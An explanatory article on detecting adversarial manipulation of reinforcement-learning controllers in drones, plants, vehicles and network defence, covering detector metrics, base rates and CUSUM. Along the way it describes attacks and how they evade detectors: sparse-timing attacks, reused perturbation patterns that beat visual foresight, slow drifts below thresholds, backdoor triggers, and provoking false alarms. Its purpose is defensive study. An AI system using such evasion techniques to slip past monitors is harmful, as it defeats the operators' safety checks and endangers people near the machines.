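# Detecting adversarial manipulation of learned controllers in safety-critical systems

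## Learned controllers and the ways they are manipulated

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical or digital system using a rule it learned by trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer, as in a conventional controller. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The resulting rule is called the policy and is usually a neural network. Companies now run such policies in walking robots and gas plants, and air forces are testing them in fighter aircraft.

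A policy can fail because it was poorly trained or because someone deliberately makes it fail, and the second case needs separate treatment. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, distinguish the two with a driving example. Even if a policy provably avoids collisions under normal conditions, an attacker who tampers with its sensor input can still force it into one. Detecting adversarial manipulation means noticing such interference in the data that the controller and the machine it controls produce, if possible before any damage occurs.

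### The control loop

A small drone that must hover ten metres above the ground is a simple example of a control loop. The drone is the plant, the engineering term for whatever a controller steers. An altimeter measures the height, and the number that reaches the controller is the observation. The policy turns the observation into an action, such as more or less thrust. The motors carry out the action, gravity and wind also affect the drone, and the altimeter measures the new height as the loop repeats. The policy has access to the height only through the observation. Each action also affects the next observation, so a mistake at one step carries over into later ones.

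A Markov decision process models the loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities *P* of reaching each next state from a given state and action, and a reward *R*, the score for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the drone, let the state be the height in whole metres, the actions be "climb one metre", "hold" and "sink one metre", and the reward be minus the number of metres between the drone and its target height of ten metres after the move. A drone hovering at ten metres earns 0 at each step, and one stuck two metres too low earns −2.

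Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one turn away counts for nine tenths of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if the policy acts from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the drone is at nine metres and its policy is a good one. Climbing brings it to ten, where it stays, so Q = 0. Holding loses one point now and nothing later, so Q = −1. Sinking loses two points now and one more, discounted, on the way back up, so Q = −2 − 0.9 = −2.9. Some training methods learn these Q-values and let the policy pick the action with the highest one. Others train a network that outputs a probability for each action.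 Either way, the policy produces a number for each action at every turn, and a detector can monitor these numbers as well as the sensor data.

Real controllers rarely have the full state, so the usual model adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, which makes the process "partially observable". An attack on a sensor changes this link between state and observation. If an attacker makes the altimeter read two metres too high while the drone is at nine metres, the policy receives a reading of eleven and chooses to descend, which is the best action at eleven metres and the worst at nine. The drone drops to eight metres, the altimeter reads ten, and the drone stays there, losing two points a turn for a return of −20, where an untouched drone would have had 0. The policy works correctly throughout, and the readings since the attack began, eleven and then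 a steady ten, look like a normal correction. The only oddity in the altimeter's record is at the onset, when the reading jumped by two metres in a single turn although the drone can climb only one.

### Where learned controllers are at work

Learned controllers are used in industry, but most public information about this use comes from vendors. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several coordinated learned controllers now directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained them in a simulator of the plant and then integrated them with the existing production control system, so that they work alongside its safety functions. Yokogawa reports that initial results from a evaluation still in progress show 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use and around 5 percent less power use. Earlier, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials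 agreed to officially adopt the same algorithm at a chemical plant after it had controlled a distillation column there for almost a year.

Learned controllers also came into use early in walking robots. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, rated published systems on a six-level scale from "simulation only" to "commercial product" and counted four-legged walking among the mature cases, with ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics all reporting learned control in their machines. At that date, learned controllers for urban driving had not advanced beyond simulators and strictly confined field tests.

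AI agents are flying combat aircraft in trials, under human supervision. Helsing (2025), a German defence company, says that its reinforcement-learning agent Centaur controlled a Gripen E fighter during test flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, described tests in which an AI agent flies a converted F-16 with a human "on the loop", meaning that a person monitors and can intervene. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights of the X-62A test jet, but does not specify whether the agent was trained with reinforcement learning. Earlier tests of this kind typically fed the aircraft simulated sensor data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous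 air intercepts via live sensors*, whereas these flights used a live infrared tracker. Live sensor data is noisy, which makes manipulation harder to detect because a detector must distinguish small deliberate changes from the sensor's own errors.

### Where an attacker can reach the loop

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies known attacks by whether they target the state the policy receives, the action it outputs, the reward it learns from, or the model itself. Most of the research is on attacks that target the state, mainly by altering observations.

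Here the attacker changes the sensor data on its way to the policy. The change must stay within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change to an observation that the attacker is assumed to be able to make. The attacker needs write access to the data, which is a strong assumption, and some knowledge of the policy. An attacker who has the network's weights ("white-box" access) can calculate which small change will do the most harm. An attacker without them ("black-box" access) can calculate the change using a substitute policy for the same task, since a change that misleads one network often misleads another.

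The first reports date from early 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies they had trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games, and found all of them vulnerable. In many cases a change of at most 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Black-box attacks did less damage but still lowered scores in most games. One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the image is stored in that format. No human would notice so small a change, but an attacker couldn't deliver it through the lens of an 8-bit camera and would have to alter the pixel values after the camera had produced them.

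Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found adversarial changes an order of magnitude more effective than random noise, so a policy's tolerance of sensor noise is weak evidence that it can resist an attacker. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced an attack that intervenes only at selected time steps. In five Atari games, it reduced the policy's reward as much as attacking every time step did, with a quarter as many interventions. According to the paper, the purpose of intervening less often was to avoid detection. Later work turned to defences and to tasks closer to real machines. For example, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, combined a detector with a filter that cleans the observation, for policies with continuous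 actions.

An altered observation can be detectable in two ways. It may conflict with earlier readings or with what the plant could physically have done, as with the drone's two-metre jump. It may also cause the policy to produce a kind of output that was rare in clean operation.

The attacks above assume that the attacker can tamper with the data. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Policies*. They pointed out that other drivers can affect what a car's camera records but cannot make a building disappear from the image. Their attacker controls only another agent in the same environment. It can practise against the target policy without limit but does not know the policy's weights. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot runs for a finish line while another tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. The adversarial policy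 won 86 percent of the time, with less than 3 percent as many training steps as the runner. It did so by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which disrupted the runner's movements.

To find out why, the researchers fixed the runner's input so that the opponent always seemed to be in a typical starting position. With this change, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78 percent of games, but the runner won 99 percent of games against the adversarial policy. The attack therefore worked mainly through what the runner observed rather than through physical obstruction. The observations during the attack gave the opponent's true position, so a check on the integrity of the sensors would have found nothing wrong.

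Gleave and colleagues did, however, find a trace of the attack inside the runner's network. They recorded the network's activations during play against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and found that the adversarial policy pushed the activations well outside the normal range. The operator of a controller can take such measurements and has a steady baseline to compare them with, because standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a policy and then freeze it. Freezing the policy also helps the attacker, because the target doesn't change. An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily an attack, though. An opponent that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the blocking games. Harmless but strange behaviour is common enough that a detector of unfamiliar situations will flag some of it.

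Retraining the runner against its adversary helped against that one adversary, but a second round of the same attack produced a new one that tripped the runner up, as Gleave (2020) recounts in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. The attack in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires still less access. Its attacking agents take no part in the target's task and influence it only through the shared surroundings. The paper reports that the target's win rate fell by 87 to 96 percent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 percent in a highway scenario and 40 percent in an intersection scenario of a driving simulator. A monitor that watches only the agents dealing directly with the controller would not be watching these attackers. Like the Atari experiments, these were done in games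 and simulators. They show that well-trained policies have such weaknesses, but not how easily anyone could exploit them on a public road.

An attacker with access to the connection between controller and plant can change commands before they reach the plant. Wu and colleagues note that small deviations in continuous control can add up to a system failure, and that such attacks often get past defences that inspect only perception. With the same access, an attacker can also carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, intercepting the feedback from the plant and replacing it. The sign to look for is a mismatch between the commands sent and the response received.

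The remaining attacks corrupt the policy before the controller is deployed, through access to the training data, the simulator, the reward signal or the finished weights. Some poisoning is easy to detect. In their survey, Wu and colleagues describe an attack that delayed or dropped rewards during training and left Atari agents playing at a nearly random level, which any acceptance test would expose. A backdoor is harder to find because the policy behaves well until it encounters a trigger, which is a pattern or event that sets off the planted behaviour. MARNet, another example from the survey, combines a trigger in the environment with poisoned actions and rewards, and the agents perform normally when the trigger is absent. Until the trigger appears, any evidence of the backdoor is in the network itself rather than in its behaviour.

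### What a detector's score means

A detector usually computes an anomaly score from its evidence and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of unattacked cases that it flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 attacked flights and 5 of 100 clean flights, its detection rate is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 5 percent. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is useful without the other. For example, a detector that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100 percent, but its false positive rate is also 100 percent.

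AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would tolerate, such as those at which half of all clean flights set off the alarm.

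All three figures hold only for the attacks tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to do as much damage as possible while keeping the score below the threshold. A detection rate for attacks designed without this knowledge is best read as an optimistic estimate.

The "case" a detector classifies can also be a whole policy, an episode or a single step. Policy-level detection tests whether somebody has tampered with the controller itself. The check can take days, and the remedy is to reject the policy before it flies. Episode-level detection tests whether a flight is under attack, from take-off to landing. Evidence can build up over many turns of the control loop, but the verdict may come after a crash. Step-level detection tests whether a single observation is false. A correct answer lets the system discard the observation before acting on it, but the detector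 has very little evidence and only a fraction of a second to produce an answer.

Figures for these tasks cannot be converted into one another. If a step-level detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean flight of 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Errors in neighbouring steps tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still far above 1 percent. Averaging the score over the whole flight reduces false alarms, but it also makes attacks on selected steps harder to detect. If a quarter of the steps are attacked, the average moves only a quarter as much as it would if every step were attacked.

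## What a missed attack and a false alarm cost

A detector that catches three quarters of attacks and wrongly flags a tenth of clean steps might be good enough for a video game but would be unusable in a car. The two cases differ in how much damage a missed attack does, how disruptive it is to respond to a false alarm, and how rare attacks are.

### Games, recommenders and machines

The harm from a manipulated recommender system can build up over weeks of recommendations, and its operator usually has days to notice. A manipulated policy that controls a machine can cause harm within a second, which leaves far less time to detect it. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), which presents a detector of hidden backdoors, reports that manipulated policies typically needed at least seven bad actions in a row to lose an Atari game and ten to lose a simulated contest between robots. If a car's policy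 makes ten decisions a second, seven bad ones take 0.7 seconds, and a car moving at 108 km/h travels 21 metres in that time.

Controllers in the power grid can be much slower. In *The ART of CityLearn*, a thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, Broda-Milian (2024) attacked simulated controllers that decide each hour whether to charge or discharge a building's battery. The attacks had significant effects and were hard to detect when the perturbations were small, but an hourly controller at least leaves time for a person to check a suspicious reading.

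Some damage is easy to undo, but nobody can reverse a fatal collision or a strike on the wrong target. A player can restart a lost game, and a company can restore last week's version of its recommender. A battery that charges at the wrong hour wastes money, and many batteries doing so at once could strain the grid, though it can normally recover.

The options after an alarm also differ between systems. A recommender can switch to a list of popular items and few users will notice. A car can slow down, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. An aircraft has to keep flying, so a pilot or a simpler fallback controller must take over.

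Recommenders constantly face cheap manipulation such as fake clicks and reviews, which gives their operators thousands of examples for tuning a detector. Someone who attacks a grid or a weapon may have a state's budget and years to prepare, as the makers of the Stuxnet malware did when they targeted Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the operator may never see a practice attempt. Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, conclude that defences which must learn from examples of attacks are not feasible in safety-critical systems, where a single attack can be catastrophic. Military attacks are also likely to bunch together, with none for years and then many in the first days of a war, so a peacetime average is a poor guide to their frequency.

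Perturbations are harmless when engineers use them to test a controller. In a simulator, an altered altimeter reading that would crash a real drone only shows the engineer where the policy fails. Broda-Milian's attacks caused no power cuts, and they revealed that some types of learned controller were far more robust than others. A detector running during such a test should still raise an alarm, because the data look the same whoever altered them. The operator therefore has to log tests separately so that these alarms don't inflate the apparent rate of real attacks.

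### When an alarm is worth raising

The costs determine how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, given everything the detector has measured. Let *M* be the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *pM* on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The alarm is worth raising when

p · M > (1 − p) · F

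which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a delivery drone lands whenever its detector raises an alarm. If an unnecessary landing costs $200 and a crash costs $20,000, the drone should land when the probability of an attack exceeds 200/20,200, or about 1 percent. Over a crowd, where a crash might cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.002 percent. The operator is right to act on alarms at such a low threshold even though most of them will be false.

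The rule assumes that a correct alarm prevents all the harm. Often it doesn't, because the response is itself expensive or comes too late. Let *D* be the cost that remains when the alarm is correct. The condition becomes

p · (M − D) > (1 − p) · F

so only the harm that the alarm averts counts in its favour. Suppose an attacker's false obstacle would delay a supply convoy by one minute if the vehicles ignored the alarm, but the alarm stops them for an hour. *D* is then larger than *M*, and the alarm makes things worse even when it is certainly correct. A gentler response, such as switching to a second sensor, might still be worthwhile.

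The probability *p* depends on both the evidence and how common attacks are. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a flag equal the odds before it, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false positive rate. In one test on the Atari game Pong, Guo and Huang's detector had a detection rate of 0.753 and a false positive rate of 0.101 per step, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 7.5. An attack is then very likely if the odds were even before the flag, but still very unlikely if they were one in a million.

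### One real alarm in 1,340

Suppose a controller with that detector makes ten decisions a second. When there is no attack, the detector raises about one false alarm a second (10 × 0.101), or about 3,600 an hour.

Suppose an attacker alters one step in every 10,000. The detector raises about 1,010 false alarms on the 9,999 clean steps and has a 75.3% chance of flagging the altered one. About one alarm in 1,340 is therefore real (0.753/(1,010 + 0.753)).

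The same detector looks very good in a laboratory test. Guo and Huang drew their test data evenly from clean and backdoored policies. If half the steps were attacked, 88 percent of the detector's flags would be correct. The two calculations use the same error rates and differ only in how common attacks are.

An attack rate of one step in 10,000 is high. At ten decisions a second, it means one altered step about every 17 minutes. If a controller runs all year and is attacked only once, for ten steps, about one alarm in 4.2 million is real. Even at the higher attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.0075 percent, with no drop in the detection rate, for half the alarms to be real.

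Under the cost rule, a flag that is right once in 1,340 times can still be worth acting on if a miss does more than about 1,340 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for a single alarm, but not when there is one every second. A car that brakes at every alarm can't complete its journey, so the harm from the false alarms is the loss of the whole journey.

These numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict how any real controller would behave. The calculation treats every step as independent, but attacks and false alarms both tend to come in runs. Glare on a camera, for example, may cause twenty false flags in two seconds and then none for an hour. The rates also come from Pong, at one detector setting. Guo and Huang tested the method only in simulators and say that nobody has validated its uncertainty score under real-world sensor noise and changing conditions.

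### Adding up weak evidence

A single flag is weak evidence, but several in quick succession are stronger. Majadas and colleagues treat detection as a search for a change point, the moment at which the data stop following the normal pattern of the environment. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method for finding change points that updates one running total at every step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

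The total starts at zero. At each step *t*, the method adds the anomaly score *xₜ* and subtracts an allowance *k*, but never lets the total drop below zero. The operator sets *k* between the average score in clean operation and the average score under attack, so the total tends to fall in clean operation and rise under attack. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Without the floor at zero, a year of clean operation could push the total so low that a later attack would take much longer to trigger the alarm.

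The Pong detector can supply the scores. Let *x* be 1 when it flags a step and 0 when it doesn't, and let *k* be 0.5. Each flagged step then adds 0.5 to the total, and each unflagged step subtracts 0.5. If the detector flags the first step, misses the second and flags the next three, the total goes 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm sounds at the fifth step.

If the steps are independent, the average waiting times can be calculated exactly from the two error rates. The table assumes ten decisions a second, a total that starts from zero, and an attacker who alters every step once the attack has begun. The last column matters because the Atari policies typically needed at least seven bad actions in a row to fail, so an alarm has to come within the first six steps to be early enough.

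| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average steps from start of attack to alarm | Attacks caught within six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one flag is enough) | 1 second | 1.3 | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 11 seconds | 3.1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 99 seconds | 5.0 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 15 minutes | 7.0 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 2.2 hours | 8.9 | 30% |
| 3.0 | 19.5 hours | 10.9 | 18% |

Each 0.5 increase in the threshold makes false alarms about nine to eleven times rarer and delays detection by about two steps. This trade-off works well for a controller that can tolerate the delay. With the same error rates and the highest threshold, a building controller that acts once an hour would have a false alarm about every 80 years and a detection delay of 11 hours. On a fast controller, if the threshold is high enough that a person can investigate every false alarm, the alarm for most attacks comes after the six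 steps in which it would still be early enough.

Even the last row doesn't solve the base-rate problem. A false alarm every 19.5 hours is about 450 a year, so with one attack a year, roughly one alarm in 450 is real. False alarms would probably be more frequent than in the table, because the glare that causes twenty flags in a row raises the total just as an attack does.

An attacker can also slow the total's growth by attacking less often. The 2017 selective attack on Atari games did as much damage as a constant one while altering only a quarter of the steps. At that rate the Pong detector would flag about 26 percent of steps, which is below the allowance of 0.5, so the total would keep falling back to zero. Lowering the allowance to 0.18 would let the total climb again, but only about a third as fast as under a constant attack, and even a long attack might end before the alarm goes off.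 A lower allowance also brings back some of the false alarms that CUSUM was meant to remove.

### When stopping is a loss

A civilian machine usually responds to an alarm by slowing down, stopping or calling a person. A military controller may have none of these options. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presents a DARPA programme in which a "red team", a group playing the enemy, attacks AI-controlled vehicles. The red team's main measure of success is a lower average speed in the ground vehicle exercise and the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that fail in the drone exercise. By these measures, the red team still succeeds if a vehicle detects the attack and stops undamaged.

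Asking the operator what to do after an alarm may not work either, because enemy jamming can cut the drone's link to the operator. Bastian cites this jamming as the reason for giving the drone autonomy, so that it can complete its mission without direct human control.

This raises *F* in the cost rule. If needlessly aborting a mission does half as much harm as letting an attack succeed, the alarm is worth raising only when the probability of an attack exceeds one third, compared with 1 percent for the delivery drone. A military controller can therefore need a higher threshold than a civilian one, even though far more is at stake, because a false alarm does so much more harm.

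A detector that triggers an automatic stop gives an attacker a reason to provoke alarms. Making a policy commit a chosen mistake requires knowledge of the policy, but setting off the detector may require only an unusual input. If every alarm stops the vehicle, the attacker can keep it stopped by repeating that input. If operators tire of the alarms and raise the detection threshold, a real attack is more likely to go unnoticed.

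### False readings in a network-defence agent

An early study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), shows the same problem in a digital system. The researchers trained controllers to defend a simulated network of 100 computers, or nodes, joined by 172 links. An intruder starts with a few compromised nodes and spreads towards a critical server. At each step the controller can isolate and repair a node, reconnect one, move the server, or do nothing.

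The reward includes the costs of both kinds of error. Leaving out a factor that makes later losses count more, it is

r = 1 − α · U/100 − c · C − m

where *U* is the number of nodes that can't reach the server, *C* is the number of newly compromised nodes, and *m* is the cost of moving the server if the controller moves it. The weights α and *c* set the price of each loss. Losing the server itself earns −1. A controller that isolates too many healthy nodes pays through *U*, and one that reacts too late pays through *C*. Without interference, the best policy in one version of the task isolated four nodes and kept 92 of the 100 connected to the server.

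The attack takes place during training. The controller receives one bit per node that indicates whether the node is compromised. At each step, the attacker can flip up to two bits to hide real intrusions and up to two to mark healthy nodes as compromised, causing false alarms that can lead the controller to disconnect working machines. The attacker can observe only a third or a half of the network and has no access to the controller, so it trains a substitute and picks the flips that most lower the estimated value of the right action. Han and colleagues found that this could still poison the controller's training.

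The readings were imperfect even before the attack, because the simulated intrusion detector caught only 90 percent of compromised nodes. Lowering that rate to about 75 percent made no obvious difference to the results. A controller that tolerates one random miss in four can still be vulnerable to a few false readings chosen by an attacker.

Their defence corrects every training example without first deciding whether an attack is happening. It searches all the nodes for the flips that would make the right action look best again, then trains on the corrected version, either alone or alongside the original. Han and colleagues report that this effectively reduced the damage and had little effect on training when there was no attack. Under the cost rule, no alarm is needed here because an unnecessary correction during training only takes some computing time, so *F* is close to zero and correcting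 everything is worthwhile. The same approach would be riskier in a live network, where a wrong correction could hide a real intrusion.

Han and colleagues modelled an attacker who did not try to avoid detection, so their results don't show how easy such an attack would be to detect. Armed forces have since begun to use AI agents on real networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the US command's general as saying that all the agents' work currently has a human in the loop. False readings could mislead these agents too, whether or not they learn by reinforcement, and the people checking their work would need a source of information that the attacker hasn't altered.

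### Testing battlefield AI

SABER is meant to find out how well such attacks work outside the laboratory. In most earlier demonstrations, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme's red team combines physical objects, electronic warfare, cyber intrusion and attacks on the AI model. Bastian, the programme manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and that attackers can also reach the surroundings, sensors and data links.

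The red team's score is

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h manages 8 km/h under attack, *P* is 0.4. The aim is to raise *R* by 20 percent over its starting value by the third of four experiments in each exercise, and by 40 percent by the fourth.

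This score gives an attack no credit for going unnoticed. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says each exercise will include experiments with the stealth of attacks and with different levels of access to the target. It also says the programme is interested in assessing vulnerability, not in defence. The exercises could therefore show which attacks a detector needs to catch, but the programme's stated goals do not include measuring detection rates or false alarms.

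The programme also focuses on the AI that interprets sensor data rather than on policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the ground exercise, the red team attacks the vehicle's perception directly and its planning and steering only indirectly. The results should still be relevant to learned controllers, which depend on the same kind of sensor data, but they won't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning reacts to that data.

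SABER moved from planning to contracts in 2026. Award records on SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) and BidPulsar show February awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation, then nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and nine months with drones. If the schedule began with the February awards, the ground exercises would last until early 2027 and the drone exercises until late that year. None of the award announcements includes test results.

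DARPA states on its *SABER* programme page that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. Anyone setting an alarm threshold therefore has no reliable record from which to estimate how often attacks occur. An operator can still calculate how common attacks would have to be for an alarm to be worth acting on. With the delivery drone's costs and the Pong detector's error rates, landing after a single flag is worthwhile only if an attacker alters more than about one step in 750.

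## Detecting altered observations

A detector can recognise an altered observation only by comparing it with a record of clean operation. Some detectors use that record to learn to predict the next observation, then compare the prediction with the observation that arrives. Others test how the policy's output changes when the observation changes slightly, count how often each action follows another, or check whether a network trained on clean data can reproduce the observation.

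### Predicting the next frame

In an Atari game, each frame follows almost entirely from the last few frames and the player's latest moves. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this regularity. At every step, a prediction network takes the recent frames and actions and produces its own version of the current frame. The policy then runs twice, once on the predicted frame and once on the frame that arrived. Each run gives a probability for every action, and the detector adds up the differences:

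D = Σₐ |π(a | predicted frame) − π(a | received frame)|

The alarm sounds when *D* exceeds a threshold *H*. Suppose a policy playing Pong gives "up", "hold" and "down" the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame. If it gives 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 on the received frame, *D* is only 0.1. If it gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, *D* is 1.6, close to the maximum of 2.

An attack is easier to detect by comparing the policy's outputs for the two frames than by comparing the frames pixel by pixel, because the attack fails unless it changes the output by a large amount. In the tests, the attacker changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a difference that small is easily lost among the prediction network's own errors.

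Lin and colleagues trained the prediction network on a million frames per game, recorded in clean play with 30 percent of the moves chosen at random. They needed no examples of attacks. They then attacked half of all steps in five games with three attack programs. Visual foresight did better than three detectors designed for image classifiers, which examine one frame at a time. The comparison was fair because it counted only attacks that changed the policy's action.

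After an alarm, the policy can act on the predicted frame instead of the received one. In the tests, this kept scores high even when the attacker altered a large share of the steps.

The method depends on good predictions. Detection got worse when Lin and colleagues used less-trained versions of the prediction network for Pong. They expect the method to work in controlled settings such as indoor robotics, but say it is hard to extend to the open world because scenes vary so much and the immediate future is uncertain.

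Another weakness is that the past frames may also be false. Lin and colleagues argued that this matters little, since the attacker designs the perturbation to mislead the policy and not the prediction network. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested this with attacks that compute one pattern and add it to frame after frame. In Pong, where final scores range from −21 to 21, the policy with visual foresight still scored 21 against an ordinary attack that computes a new change for each frame. Against four attacks that reuse one pattern, it averaged −21.0, −19.7, 0.4 and 0.7. One possible reason is that a pattern present in every past frame carries over into the predicted frame, so the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted frame as on the observed one.

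These attacks are also practical. Adding a ready-made pattern took Tekgul and Marchal about 0.03 milliseconds, while a new frame arrives every 17 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues describe other work in which a constant perturbation lowered performance more than one that changed from frame to frame.

Lin and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. They suggested that such an attacker would have to start altering frames earlier to mislead the prediction network too, and would therefore be easier to notice. The constant patterns weaken this argument, because they evaded the detector in Pong without targeting the prediction network.

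### Predicting the plant's response

Many controllers receive a short list of measurements instead of an image. A dynamics model predicts the next measurements from the present ones and the chosen action. Haider and colleagues published a detector of this type in 2023, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), and *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on faster detection, still calls it the state of the art. PEDM trains several networks on clean data, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the next state. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, implement it by drawing several predictions from each network and scoring the received state *s′* by its distance from the closest one:

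z = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖², taken over all the predictions ŝ′

Suppose the hovering drone is holding its height at nine metres, and the networks predict 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 metres. A reading of 9.05 is 0.05 from the closest prediction, which gives a squared distance, or score, of 0.0025. A false reading of 11 is 1.9 from the closest prediction and scores 3.61. Using the closest prediction keeps the score low whenever at least one prediction is about right, so ordinary noise rarely causes an alarm.

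The alarm threshold is the highest score in a set of clean transitions that the networks did not train on. If clean transitions are independent and the plant doesn't change, a new clean transition has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above a threshold set from *n* transitions. With 100,000 transitions in the set and ten decisions a second, this gives about one false alarm every 2.8 hours. Setting the threshold this way doesn't account for how many attacks the detector misses or how late it catches them.

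Newer detectors use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold by ranking the detector's scores on clean calibration data. It can guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution, as long as future clean data resemble the calibration data. It doesn't guarantee what share of attacks the detector will catch.

A dynamics model can miss an attack when each step looks plausible. The drone's steady two-metre error shows only in the first jump, and a slow drift avoids even that. If the highest clean score is 0.04, the error can grow by up to 0.2 metres per step without an alarm. At 0.1 metres per step, it reaches two metres in 20 steps, or two seconds. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that prediction errors are unlikely to expose anomalies that are spread over time and barely affect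 each transition. It also criticises judging each score alone and ignoring the history. CUSUM would help only if the drift raises the average score above the allowance. Illusory attacks would give it no excess to accumulate, because their false observations follow the same statistics as real ones.

One response is to score a stretch of readings instead of a single transition. The detector DEXTER computes 794 statistics from each sensor's recent readings. For each sensor, an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate one point from the rest, turns these statistics into an anomaly score. DEXTER then averages the scores over all sensors. Averaging can obscure a deliberate attack, because the attacker may need to alter only one sensor. In a plant with 20 sensors, an increase in one sensor's score raises the average by only a twentieth as much.

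*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different score, based on how probable a transition is forwards compared with backwards. An anomaly can raise or lower this contrast, so the method measures the contrast's absolute distance from its normal value. It divides that distance by the normal spread at that point in the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

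Averaging the score over several steps makes attacked and clean data easier to separate but delays the alarm. Suppose the score is 1 in clean operation and 5 under attack, with an alarm at 3. Without averaging, the alarm sounds on the first attacked step. With a 20-step average, it sounds on the tenth, which is too late for a controller that can fail after seven bad actions. A single altered step raises the average by only 0.2, too little to trigger the alarm. The method also needs a normal value for each moment of an episode. This can work for a robot that always starts from the same position, but a chemical plant that runs for months has no natural starting point.

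Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors, including PEDM, CUSUM and an autoencoder, on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Several methods detected altered observations and sudden changes of regime with high accuracy. Delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to actions were difficult to detect. A delayed reading is a true reading that arrives late, so it can look normal on its own. The anomalies were faults generated by a fixed procedure, whereas an attacker would choose alterations to evade the detector. High accuracy on altered observations in this test is therefore limited evidence that a detector would catch an attack.

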